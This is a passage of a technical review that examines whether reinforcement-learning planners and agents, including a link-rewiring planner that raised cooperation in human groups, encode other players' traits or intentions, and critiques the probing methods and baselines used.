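The planner never receives θ, so θ is a hidden trait. In the same surroundings, raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 2.7, which would raise a player's chance of cooperating from 50% to 73%. But differences in surroundings can outweigh differences in θ. Suppose the β terms add up to 1 for a player among cooperators and to −1 for a player among defectors. A player with θ = −0.5 among cooperators then cooperates 62% of the time, while a player with θ = 0.5 among defectors cooperates 38% of the time. Ranking these two by how often they cooperate would put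 the first player higher, even though the second has the higher θ.

The probability that a simulated player accepts a recommendation depends only on whether the recommendation is to make or break a link and whether the other player cooperated in the last round. The four resulting probabilities are the same for every player. They do not depend on θ, so a player's response to a recommendation gives no information about its disposition.

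McKee and colleagues fitted the β values, the acceptance probabilities, and the mean and spread of θ to data from 560 people in three comparison conditions. The simulated players should therefore be most realistic in the kinds of network that arose in those conditions. The planner later created a different kind of network, so only a test on people could show whether its training still applied.

McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies of the planner from different random starting weights. The copies learned similar policies, and the researchers chose one of the best for the tests on people. Networks that give similar recommendations can still differ internally, so results from probing the chosen copy may not hold for the other 29.

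### Results with human groups

Planners do not always get a test on people. A later one, by Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, divides resources instead of changing links, and its results come only from simulation. McKee and colleagues compared their learned planner with three alternatives, using different participants for each:

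- In static networks, the links never changed.
- With random recommendations, the planner proposed changing 30% of all possible links in each round, chosen at random.
- With cooperative clustering, a fixed rule first separated defectors from cooperators, then connected cooperators with each other. It also proposed changing a random 5% of possible links.

Across the four conditions, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start.

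| Condition | Groups | Participants | Cooperation in round 15 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | 11 | 176 | 42.8% | −0.24 |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 208 | 57.0% | −0.13 |
| Cooperative clustering | 11 | 176 | 61.2% | −0.07 |
| Learned planner | 13 | 208 | 77.7% | +0.04 |

The trend is a coefficient from a statistical model of individual choices, and a negative value means that cooperation fell over the game. There is strong evidence that the learned planner did better than the alternatives, with a difference of 5.4 standard errors even against cooperative clustering, the next best. The evidence that it raised cooperation above the starting level is weaker, since the 95% confidence interval for its trend runs from 0.01 to 0.07. Groups with the learned planner also accumulated more capital than the others and divided it more equally.

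### What the planner recommended

McKee and colleagues sorted the planner's recommendations by the two players' latest choices. In the table, each pair counts once per round.

| Latest choices | No link: planner recommends one | Linked: planner recommends removal |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% of 1,854 | 3% of 12,324 |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% of 2,631 | 50% of 5,268 |
| Both defected | 0% of 809 | 100% of 514 |

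The counts add up to 23,400, which is 120 possible pairs times 15 rounds times 13 groups, so the planner could make a recommendation about every pair in every round. Multiplying the rates by the counts gives about 35 proposed changes per round, compared with 36 for the random planner. The learned planner's advantage therefore came from which links it proposed changing.

The planner followed an almost fixed rule for pairs of cooperators and pairs of defectors, but its treatment of mixed pairs changed during the game. Early on, over rounds 1 to 4, it suggested an average of 1.4 new links to cooperators per defector per round. Over the last four rounds, that average was only 0.9. In those last rounds, the planner also recommended cutting existing links between cooperators and defectors more often. Because the planner's neural network has no memory, this shift must come from its current input.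 The cause could be the round number, if the global features include it, or the current links and choices.

An estimate of cooperativeness would be most useful for pairs made up of a cooperator and a defector. The planner recommended cutting half of the existing links between such pairs. The stage of the game partly explains which links it chose. The planner might also have distinguished habitual defectors from people who had defected once, as far as their links revealed this, or it might have responded only to the size and make-up of their neighbourhoods. The recommendation rates fit any of these explanations. McKee and colleagues report that the network's activations tracked how cooperative participants were, although a follow-up planner that used only the latest choices and the round number worked about as well.

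These recommendations produced a core–periphery structure, in which a densely connected core is surrounded by players who have fewer links and connect mainly to the core. On average, 96.7% of the players in the core were cooperators and 61.2% of those in the periphery were defectors. By the last round, cooperators had about six more neighbours than defectors. Defectors had few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators, while cooperators had many neighbours of both types.

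Under the learned planner, players showed little tendency to link with others who made the same choice. McKee and colleagues measured this on a scale where zero means no tendency either way. The learned planner's groups scored −0.06, not reliably different from zero, while the groups with cooperative clustering scored 0.10.

### Why an earlier conciliatory strategy failed

Most earlier work suggested separating defectors from cooperators. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that people kept cooperating if they could change their links often, but cooperation declined when links were fixed or rarely changed. People tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

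Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, compared separation directly with a conciliatory strategy. Their game had the same payoffs and also put 16 people in each group, but it lasted 30 rounds. In every round, some randomly chosen players could make or break a link. The researchers added 16 bots, each linked to one person. The bots always cooperated and offered their human neighbours extra chances to change links with other people. Each condition had eight groups.

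| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a link with a random player | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that cooperated but offered no changes made no real difference, so the offers caused these effects. Offering new links with cooperators was meant to draw defectors into cooperating, but cooperation ended lower than with no bots.

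Shirado and Christakis explain the failure by how people responded to their neighbours. People were less likely to cooperate if they had more neighbours, and more likely to if more of those neighbours cooperated. Linking a cooperator to a defector gives the cooperator an extra neighbour who doesn't cooperate, which makes the cooperator more likely to defect.

The learned planner also connected defectors to cooperators, especially early on, but it recommended cutting every link between two defectors and half of the links between defectors and cooperators. The conciliatory bots never recommended cutting any links. The large core may also have helped, because a cooperator with ten cooperating neighbours who gains a link to a defector still has 91% of neighbours cooperating, compared with 67% for a cooperator who started with only two.

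In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis increased cooperation with a single bot that combined the two approaches. If a person linked to the bot defected, the bot dropped that person and connected to a cooperator instead. If the person cooperated, the bot offered them the chance to cut a link with a defecting neighbour or, if they had none, to add a link with another cooperator. In later rounds, it mostly offered new links. This does not show that the conciliatory strategy works, because the bot made these offers only to people who were already cooperating.

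In the first experiment, bots that helped people cut links with defectors brought cooperation to 79.4%, slightly above the 77.7% that McKee and colleagues' learned planner reached. McKee and colleagues also tested a clustering rule based on this separation strategy. It reached only 61.2%, but their games were half as long and their groups contained no cooperative bots. The learned planner therefore beat one version of the strategy under the same conditions, but these results don't show whether it would beat the original.

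When bots helped people cut links with defectors, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors, so self-interest could explain the rise in cooperation. Under the learned planner, however, defectors' average earnings never fell below cooperators'. For example, a cooperator with twelve neighbours, ten of them cooperating, earns 0.40 in a round, while a defector with only five cooperating neighbours earns 0.50.

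The planner may have learned a strategy that leaves defection profitable because of how the simulated players behave. Their rule for cooperating does not compare cooperators' earnings with defectors', so lowering defectors' relative earnings could not by itself have changed their behaviour in training. People can compare earnings, yet cooperation among them still rose. McKee and colleagues suggest that a preference for fairness and a tendency to conform probably contributed.

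## What the planner's network encodes about cooperativeness

McKee and colleagues show that the planner's recommendations depend strongly on the two players' latest choices. They then report, in the main text's only sentence on the planner's inner workings, that a representation analysis provides "convergent evidence" that the planner "learns to encode and track the cooperativeness of the human participants". They leave the details to a supplement and do not name the layer they analysed, define cooperativeness, describe the method or give a score in the main text.

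Cooperativeness here could mean a player's latest choice or their lasting tendency to cooperate. Encoding the latest choice would be unremarkable, because the planner receives every player's latest choice as input, and its neural network could track these choices from round to round just by copying them into its activations. An estimate of each player's lasting tendency would be more interesting, but the main text does not establish that the planner has one. The word "convergent" slightly favours the first meaning, because the finding it refers to is about latest choices.

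### The methods that McKee and colleagues cite

McKee and colleagues cite two earlier works for the representation analysis, including *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020), which tests attribution methods. These methods assign each part of the input a weight for how much it contributed to the network's output. A simple one multiplies each input value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value.

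Suppose a planner's score for keeping the link between A and B is 3a + b, where a and b are 1 for a player who cooperated and 0 for one who defected. Multiplying each input by its weight gives A's choice an attribution of 3 and B's an attribution of 1 if both cooperated. If A defected, A's choice gets 3 × 0 = 0, even though the defection lowered the score by 3. A method called integrated gradients can give defection a nonzero attribution because it measures each input from a neutral baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, A's defection gets 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5.

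Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested such attribution methods on problems with known answers. For example, they trained networks to recognise molecules that contain a benzene ring, so a correct attribution should pick out the ring's atoms. One of the four network designs they tested, Graph Nets, is the planner's type. Even among the best tenth of the trained networks, all of which predicted correctly more than 95% of the time, the accuracy of attributions on Graph Nets varied widely for every method and task. The researchers suggest that networks with so many parameters can reach different solutions from different starting weights, and that the global vector may mix in information that belongs to individual nodes. The planner also has a global vector, so an attribution computed on a single trained copy would be weak evidence about how such planners work in general.

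Attribution also differs from probing in that it measures how much each input influenced a recommendation. It can assign a weight to A's latest choice or A's links, but not to A's lasting cooperativeness, which is not part of the input.

In the other work, *Deep reinforcement learning with relational inductive biases* (2019), Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues report in the abstract that their agent's internal representations "reflected important structure about the problem and the agent's intentions". These are the agent's own intentions, not another player's. An earlier version, *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes an analysis of this kind in detail.

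The agent in that version plays Box-World, a puzzle in which it has to open locked boxes in the right order, using the key from one box to open the next. Its neural network has a vector for each location in the room and updates them by attention:

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ,

where vⱼ is computed from object j, and the weights wᵢⱼ, which sum to one, set how much each object contributes to the update for object i. Zambaldi and colleagues inspected these weights. In one set, each key gave most of its weight to the locks it could open.

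However, a key and its lock had the same colour, so the network might only have been matching colours. Zambaldi and colleagues repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours, and the network's attention still linked keys to the right locks. They also tested the agent on levels that required key-lock combinations it had never needed in training. It solved 97% of them, while an agent without attention solved 13%. The claim about the planner needs a similar check to rule out a match already visible in the input.

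The attention analysis does not carry over, because the planner's neural network adds its vectors together without attention weights. Attention weights can also be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* averaged them across a network's layers to get one score per link, but *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations* (2024) found that simple averaging is not enough to explain how a graph network with attention behaves. In the 2018 version, Zambaldi and colleagues describe their approach as an alternative to trying "to directly characterize the internal representations".

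It is therefore unclear from the two citations what McKee and colleagues did. They may have computed attributions, compared the vectors of cooperators and defectors, or fitted a probe. Only the last two would directly test what the activations contain.

### What a memoryless network could know

Because the planner has no memory, its activations cannot contain more information about a player's lasting cooperativeness than its current input does. That input consists of the current links, everyone's latest choice and possibly the round number. A player's own latest choice is some evidence of the trait, and any further evidence has to come from the neighbours' choices or the links. McKee and colleagues do not report in the main text how much those two sources add, but the model of the simulated players and the recommendation rates they published allow a rough estimate.

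Neighbours' choices help to show what a player's own choice reveals about its disposition. Suppose half the simulated players have a disposition θ of 1 and half have −1, and the other terms in their rule for cooperating add up to 1 among cooperators and −1 among defectors. A player who defects among cooperators then has an 81% chance of being the less cooperative kind. For a player who defects among defectors, the chance is only 64%, because defecting neighbours make both kinds of player more likely to defect. These figures are based on the neighbours' choices that the player was reacting to. The planner instead receives their choices from the latest round, which are probably similar but not identical.

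A neural network without memory could make this correction with little computation, and it would then estimate the trait better than the latest choice alone does. In the example, the log odds are a weighted sum of the player's own choice and the surroundings, so a linear probe could calculate them if it had the number of cooperating neighbours. Message passing adds up information from each player's links, so even an untrained graph network would probably provide at least a rough version of this number.

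The links that the planner receives with the latest choices could contain information about earlier rounds, because they partly reflect its previous recommendations, which depended on the choices one round earlier.

To see how far back this record goes, consider a player, A, and another player who always cooperates. Let p be the chance that they have a link, and q the chance that a recommended change takes effect. With the planner's average recommendation rates, the chance of a link after A cooperates is

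p′ = (1 − 0.03q)p + 0.99q(1 − p),

and after A defects it is

p′ = (1 − 0.50q)p + 0.58q(1 − p).

If A is in a group with 15 such cooperators and has just cooperated, the expected number of links depends on A's earlier choices as follows:

| A's choices before the latest round | Links if every change takes effect | Links if half take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Defected only one round earlier | 7.5 | 11.0 |
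| Defected only two rounds earlier | 14.7 | 12.8 |
| Defected only three rounds earlier | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| Always defected | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The more readily people accept the recommendations, the less their links reveal about their past. If every recommended change takes effect, A's links reflect what A did one round earlier and almost nothing before that, so a habitual defector looks almost the same as someone who defected only in that round. If only half the changes take effect, some older links survive, and the two differ by about three links. Chance alone would make each count vary by about two, so the planner would still often confuse them.

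The calculation is rough because it uses rates averaged over the whole game, although the planner became stricter in later rounds, and leaves out defections by the other players. If the planner tended to cut more links from players who already had few, the record would last longer. Still, the calculated gap of 6.5 links between steady cooperators and steady defectors is close to the 6.2 that McKee and colleagues measured between cooperators and defectors in the last round.

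The planner could therefore have more information than each player's latest choice, but probably not much more. A high probe score for the latest choice would be unsurprising, but one for lasting cooperativeness would need explaining, since the activations can contain a long history of individual choices only if the links do.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Simulated players offer the cleanest test, because the experimenter knows each one's disposition θ exactly. A researcher could run the finished planner with thousands of them and fit a probe that predicts θ from the vector the neural network computes for each player. The researcher should score the probe separately for players who have just cooperated and players who have just defected. Within each group, every player made the same latest choice, so a probe that relies only on that choice will score an AUC of 0.5.

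If the AUC is higher, the next step is to find out why by fitting the same probe to a short list of facts about each player: the latest choice, the number of links, the number of cooperating neighbours and the round. This list is a fairer baseline than the raw table of links and choices, because a linear probe cannot compute the number of cooperating neighbours from that table. If the probe does no better on the activations than on the list, the evidence is available in the activations, but the network does not combine it in any way that helps the probe. Running the probe on untrained copies of the network would show how much of the score comes from message passing alone.

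The recordings of human groups would allow another test. In the 11 groups with static networks, the links never changed, so they contain no record of anyone's choices. The researcher could run those games through the trained planner, probe for how often each person cooperated in the other rounds, and compare the score with that from groups the planner had rewired. A much higher score in the rewired groups would suggest that the links supply most of the information. The planner's actions also could not have influenced how often people cooperated in the static groups. But its training would seldom have included such networks late in a game, so its activations might be unusual.

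The groups with random recommendations would be less suitable because their links can come to reflect players' past choices, even though the planner ignored those choices. In the model McKee and colleagues fitted to people's behaviour, a player's chance of accepting a recommendation depends on whether the other player has just cooperated.

Each group has to go entirely into either the training or the held-out data, so with only 13 groups under the learned planner and 11 static ones, the scores would be imprecise. Memorising individuals should be a smaller problem, since each person played in only one group.

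To test whether the planner uses an estimate of cooperativeness, a researcher would have to change that estimate. Pairs of one cooperator and one defector would suit this test best, because the planner followed an almost fixed rule for other pairs. The researcher could leave the input unchanged and alter one defector's vector between the two message-passing steps so that the probe classifies the player as more cooperative. If the planner uses the estimate, it should then recommend cutting fewer of that player's links to cooperators. Repeating the test on the other 29 trained copies would show whether the result is specific to the copy that McKee and colleagues chose.

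### Planners that use less information

McKee and colleagues also built a simple "encouragement" planner from the patterns in the learned planner's recommendations, to test whether those patterns were enough to explain the learned planner's success. For each pair of players, the encouragement planner uses a probability that depends only on the pair's latest choices and the round number. If a cooperator and a defector are linked, it recommends cutting the link with a probability of 4.8% in round 1 and 72.2% in the final round.

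They also built two planners that ignore players' choices, to test whether having many links could be enough to keep cooperation high. The "neutral" planner was meant to match how densely connected the groups became under the learned planner. The other was designed to connect everyone as much as possible.

| Planner | What it uses about players' choices | Groups | Participants | Trend in cooperation (95% interval) |
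|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Latest choices, with the links | 13 | 208 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
| Encouragement | Latest choices, with the round number | 14 | 224 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.06) |
| Neutral | Nothing | 12 | 192 | −0.17 (−0.19 to −0.14) |
| Maximum connectivity | Nothing | 13 | 208 | −0.51 (−0.55 to −0.46) |

Cooperation fell under both planners that ignored choices. Under maximum connectivity, groups had more links than under the learned planner, but cooperation fell even faster than in static networks, where the trend was −0.24. Having many links therefore cannot explain the learned planner's success. The neutral planner is a slightly less convincing control. McKee and colleagues found no significant difference in density between its groups and the learned planner's, but their test statistic (t = −1.93) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06 before correction for multiple comparisons,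 so the neutral planner may not have matched the density exactly.

The encouragement planner did about as well as the learned one (z = −0.3), and its groups developed the same core–periphery structure. It does not estimate anyone's lasting cooperativeness. It does not use a player's links or neighbours to decide which defectors to give another chance, and it treats a habitual defector the same as a first-time one. If the learned planner did distinguish between the two, this did not detectably increase cooperation.

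This is the best evidence about whether the planner needs a richer estimate, and it suggests that the planner does not. A planner has to respond to what players do, since the planners that ignored choices failed, but the latest choices and the round number seem to be enough. A plausible reason is that the planner can revise its recommendations after every round. If it treats a habitual defector as an occasional one, it can correct the mistake as soon as the player defects again. A trait estimate would probably be more useful if links were permanent or hard to change.

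The encouragement planner shows that a planner can get similar results without estimating cooperativeness, but the learned planner may still contain such an estimate. It may encode cooperativeness without using it, as the language networks trained on past-tense sentences did with tense. Or it may use cooperativeness to choose which links to cut, but with too small an effect on cooperation for the experiment to detect.

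The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the planners are equally good. McKee and colleagues report a p-value of 1.000 here, after correcting for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.76 (z = −0.3), and neither value is the probability that the planners are equivalent.

The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.015 for each trend and about 0.02 for the difference between them, so the 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.04 either side of the estimate. If the trend is the change in the log odds of cooperating per round, as is usual in such models, 0.04 adds up to 0.56 over the 14 rounds after the first. That would raise a player's chance of cooperating from 70% to about 80%. The experiment therefore cannot exclude a difference of around ten percentage points by the end of the game, in either direction.

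To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide beforehand the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the likely range of the difference lies within that limit. If they chose a trend difference of 0.02, or about five percentage points by the last round, they would need roughly three times as many groups for each planner, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

A more direct experiment would add a trait estimate to the encouragement planner and change nothing else. One version would cut links to defectors at random, as the planner does now, and the other would cut the same number of links, but to the people who had defected most often. If the second version did better, that would show that knowing the trait is useful in this game, whether or not the learned planner had learned to use it.

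### How researchers explained later planners

Later work on planners has mostly also explained learned policies by describing their behaviour or replacing them with simpler rules. In *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems*, Chen and Heydari (2024) trained a manager that adds and removes links among simulated agents who imitate others with higher earnings. One part of the manager picks an agent, then another part picks a link of that agent to add or remove. With 16 agents, the manager makes two choices among at most 16 options each instead of one choice among 120 pairs.

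Chen and Heydari use the networks the manager creates to explain what it learned. When agents seldom imitate each other, it builds a core–periphery network with cooperators in the core, much like the one in the human groups. When they imitate each other often, defection spreads quickly and the network becomes sparse and chain-like. A similar network does not imply that the two planners encode similar things about the agents, since the encouragement planner produced a core and periphery without a neural network.

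Chen and Heydari limit their planner's graph network to two layers because, with too many layers, the vectors for different nodes become hard to tell apart. A probe for an individual's trait would then have less information to distinguish one agent from another. The planner that rewired human groups also used two message-passing steps.

Oin and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to divide the resources that simulated players contribute to local pools. Equal shares reduced cooperation to almost nothing, and shares in proportion to contributions kept it at only about 50%, with high inequality. The learned planner raised it to nearly 100% with much less inequality. Oin and colleagues then distilled its policy into two simpler rules. In networks where everyone has a similar number of links, the division depends on how many resources are available. Where some players have far more links than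 others, it depends on the number of links. This second rule protects players with few links from running out of resources, rewards those in the middle for contributing, and makes the best connected share more.

The second rule came close to the learned planner's results and was more robust to changes in the network or the game's settings. Neither rule uses an estimate of how cooperative a player is. There may have been little to estimate, because these players revise their strategies by comparing payoffs, whereas the simulated players in the rewiring game have fixed dispositions. A player's resources and position may therefore predict its future behaviour better than any lasting trait.

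Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner that divides a common fund among four people. Each person can keep the money or return some of it, and what they return grows and refills the fund. The preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), describes the rules they compared it with. In round t, player i receives

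eᵢ = wR/4 + (1 − w)R × cᵢ/Σc,

where R is the size of the fund, cᵢ is what the player returned in the previous round and Σc is what all four returned. Setting w to 1 gives everyone an equal share, while setting it to 0 rewards people in proportion to what they returned.

Equal shares usually led people to stop contributing, and proportional shares often left only one player in the game. People kept about 150% more money in total under the learned planner than under the proportional rule. With the planner, 65% of games lasted to the final round, and all four players were still receiving money in 55% of those. Under the proportional rule, 60% of games lasted that long, but in none of them were all four players still receiving money.

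To explain this, Koster and colleagues examined how the planner's offers changed with the size of the fund and with what each player had returned in earlier rounds. They found that it offered more when the fund was large and often cut off players who returned too little, but only briefly. From these patterns they built a simple rule that performed about as well and was more popular with players. As with the encouragement planner, matching the planner's results with a simple rule doesn't show what information its neural network holds.

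Probing could add more here than in the rewiring game, because this planner has a memory. Suppose two people have just returned the same amount from the same offer, with the same sum in the fund, but one has been generous throughout and the other has only just started to contribute. A probe could test whether the planner's memory holds a lasting estimate of how cooperative each person is or only their last few contributions.

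## Two early studies: other agents' goals in a navigation task, and game knowledge in Capture the Flag

In 2018, five years before McKee and colleagues described their planner, two groups probed policies for information about other agents. One looked for the destinations of an agent's partners in a navigation task, and the other looked for facts about the state of play in a video game. Both decoded a good deal of information, but neither looked for a lasting trait such as cooperativeness or altered the activations to see whether behaviour changed.

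### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks on a flat surface. The reward at each step is in effect

r = −Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ − c,

where dᵢⱼ measures how far agent j is from landmark i, and c counts the collisions. The agents do best when each landmark has one agent on it, so each agent should head for a landmark that the others will leave free.

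Each policy receives 14 numbers, which give the agent's own velocity and position and the positions of the three landmarks and the two other agents relative to itself. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. The training algorithm, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), also uses a second network that estimates future reward from every agent's observations and actions. Once trained, the policy acts without this second network and uses only its own 14 numbers.

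After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the networks and ran 4,000 test episodes of 25 steps each. They then fitted linear probes to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the last step. They used a separate probe for each time step to see how early in an episode the information was available. They also fitted the same kind of probe to the 14 inputs and to the network's output actions.

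Probes on the first hidden layer were 50% to 70% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the second layer and on the raw observations were less accurate, and probes on the actions were close to chance. First-layer accuracy was above chance from the first step and rose during the episode. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), an extended journal version, reports a first-layer range of 55% to 80%, averaged over four splits of the data.

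Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer is less informative because it is closer to the output and mainly encodes the agent's own next action. An agent's own destination was generally easier to decode than its partners' destinations.

### What a snapshot of positions reveals

The researchers concluded that the agents modelled each other's intentions, and the journal version defines an intention as a plan to cover a specific landmark. But the probe's label is the landmark where the other agent ended up, whether or not it was heading there at the time.

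The policy also has very little information from which to infer the other agents' plans. Its input includes their positions but not their velocities, and it has no memory, so it cannot compare positions over time. An agent halfway between two landmarks therefore looks the same whichever one it is moving towards.

The rest is mostly geometry, because agents tend to end up at landmarks near them. The researchers suggest this is why the probes beat chance at the first step. It probably also explains much of the later rise in accuracy, since the other agents get closer to their destinations as the episode goes on. At the last step there is nothing left to predict, because the label depends only on the agents' positions at that moment.

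A linear probe does poorly on the raw observation, even though it contains all the positions, because the nearest landmark is not a linear function of them. Suppose two landmarks and another agent are on a line, with positions measured from the agent whose network we are probing. Landmark 1 is at 4, landmark 2 is at −4 and the other agent is at 3, so landmark 1 is nearer to it. If we flip the line, these positions become −4, 4 and −3. Landmark 1 is still nearer, but any weighted sum of the three positions has changed sign, so a linear probe that chose landmark 1 before the flip will choose landmark 2 after it. Adding a constant to the sum would help little if each landmark is the nearer one equally often.

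One hidden layer removes this difficulty. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. For a landmark at l and an agent at a, the outputs of two such units can add up to the distance between them:

max(0, l − a) + max(0, a − l) = |l − a|.

A linear probe on the hidden layer can then compare distances.

Matiisen and colleagues attribute the gap in probe accuracy between the raw observation and the first layer to a transformation the agents learned. However, 128 units with random weights would also compute many nonlinear functions of the 14 inputs, and a probe might combine these into a rough measure of distance. They report no comparison with untrained networks, so their results don't show how much of the first layer's accuracy came from training.

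A journal reviewer of the extended version called the conclusion about intentions "a very big claim" and asked for more justification. In response, Matiisen and colleagues added the cross-validation and tested each accuracy statistically against the chance level of 33%. These additions make luck an implausible explanation, though it was already unlikely with thousands of episodes. A more useful baseline would be a probe on the six distances between the two other agents and the three landmarks. If that probe did as well as the one on the first layer, the network would have encoded nothing about its partners' destinations beyond how near they were to each landmark.

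Even at the last step, first-layer accuracy stayed below 100%. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that this is because an agent only needs information about whether its target landmark will be free, not about which partner is going where. If so, they may have probed for the wrong property. A probe for whether each landmark would be free might have been more accurate, and it would have been closer to what the agent needs for its decision.

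### Favourite landmarks

The accuracies above come from a modified training scheme, because the original one gave misleading results. Agents trained together under the original scheme came to favour particular landmarks. The table shows how often each agent covered each landmark in one training run, counting only the 48% of episodes that ended with exactly one agent at every landmark.

| Landmark covered | By agent 1 | By agent 2 | By agent 3 |
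|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Landmark 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Landmark 3 | 1% | 0% | 99% |

In these episodes, a probe that always predicted agent 3's favourite landmark, without using the activations, would be right 99% of the time. The same strategy would be right 74% of the time for agent 1 and 75% for agent 2. The probes' very high scores in the original scheme therefore don't show that the networks encoded anything about their partners.

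The agents had little need for such an encoding. If agent 3 goes to landmark 3 in almost every episode, agent 1 can learn during training to leave that landmark alone. Agent 1 then stores this in its weights, where it is the same in every episode. A probe can't detect it, because probing relies on activations that differ from case to case.

To stop agents from favouring particular landmarks, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents at the start of each training episode. This order determines where each agent's position appears in the others' input. Without shuffling, the same two input numbers always gave the position of the agent that favoured landmark 3, and a network could rely on this. After shuffling, those numbers could give any partner's position.

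This largely solved the problem of unequal classes, but the journal version reports that the agents still had some preferences among landmarks. The researchers use these preferences to explain why probes on the raw observations and the actions did not score exactly 33%. Always guessing each agent's most common landmark would therefore have been a better baseline than 33%.

### Partners that always go to the same place

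Matiisen and colleagues also tested how well the agents coped with unfamiliar partners. They put one trained agent with two scripted partners, called "Sheldon" agents, each of which went straight to its own fixed landmark in every episode. That left the third landmark for the trained agent. The next table gives the share of episodes in which all three landmarks were covered, for the same training run as before. With the trained agent's usual partners, the group had succeeded in 48% of episodes.

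| Only free landmark | With agent 1 | With agent 2 | With agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

Success fell to 3% when the only free landmark was the one agent 1 used least, but rose above 48% when it was the one agent 1 used most, because the scripted partners always did their part.

The 3% comes from agents trained under the original scheme, in which the favourites made the probes' scores uninformative, while the 50% to 70% decoding accuracy comes from agents trained with shuffling, whose preferences were much weaker. The results therefore don't show an agent that encoded its partners' destinations and then failed to act on them. The test does show that agents trained with the same partners can depend on those partners' habits so heavily that they can't take the only free landmark.

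The shuffled agents coped better. The journal version gives average success rates over five training runs:

| Training scheme | With usual partners | With fixed-landmark partners |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| All agents share one network | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Several versions of each agent | 60.8% | 29.5% |

The success rates with fixed-landmark partners are also some evidence that the agents used information about their partners. An agent that ignored its partners would go to the same landmark in a given layout whichever one was free, so it could succeed in at most one of the three cases. Its average success rate could be at most about 33%, or slightly higher because two landmarks nearly coincide in some layouts. The shuffled agents averaged 40.4%, so their choices must have depended on where their partners were.

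The agents may still not have used an estimate of where their partners were going. An agent could reach 40.4% by avoiding any landmark near another agent, without encoding where each partner will end up. Matiisen and colleagues could have tested this by changing a partner's encoded destination without changing its position, but they did not.

### Game knowledge in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied Capture the Flag, a much harder game in which two teams each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. A dropped flag counts as "stray" until someone picks it up.

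The agents receive only the pixels of their first-person view and the points they score. The map changes from game to game. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together for about 450,000 games, so each agent met a variety of teammates and opponents. The trained agents won more often than strong human players, and a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans.

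These agents have a memory, unlike those in the navigation task. Their network has two recurrent parts, one that updates at every step and one that updates more slowly, and both can write to and read from a separate memory module. The agents' hidden state can therefore contain information about players and flags that are no longer in view.

Jaderberg and colleagues say an agent has knowledge of a feature of the game if logistic regression, a linear probe for yes-or-no questions, can accurately predict the feature from the agent's internal state. They wrote 40 questions, such as whether the agent has the flag or whether it saw its teammate recently. They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features.

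The researchers fitted the probes to 4.5 million game situations, the equivalent of 1,000 five-minute games from one player's viewpoint. They balanced the regression so that the rarer answer to each question counted as much as the more common one, and they kept each game whole when splitting the data for cross-validation. Both practices met the standards for probing set out earlier.

The agent's hidden state was especially informative about features that depend on the past. The probe predicted whether both flags were stray with an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for a probe on a weaker agent trained against copies of itself.

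The 70% is a comparison between two trained agents, not an input baseline. The agents differed in memory, training opponents and rewards, any of which could have caused the gap. Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of the stronger agent, a control the navigation study lacked. They did not report a probe on the raw pixels, although that would have been a weak test, since recognising a flag in an image takes nonlinear processing.

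More importantly, players can see the flag status on screen, so a network could answer some of the questions by reading this display, without keeping track of the other players. In one possible example, the researchers measured which pixels most affected a unit that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag. At first these were the pixels showing the opponents, but once someone had tagged the flag carrier and the flag was back at base, they were the pixels of the on-screen information.

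Jaderberg and colleagues also probed the agent at several stages of training. Features of the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by those of the opponents' base and of picking up the flag. Features related to tagging and to the teammate's situation came later. The researchers point out that the early features were the immediately useful ones. This fits the idea that reward shapes what a network encodes, but some features may also be easier to learn from pixels, regardless of their use. An agent's own base looks the same throughout a game, while a teammate moves around and is often out of sight.

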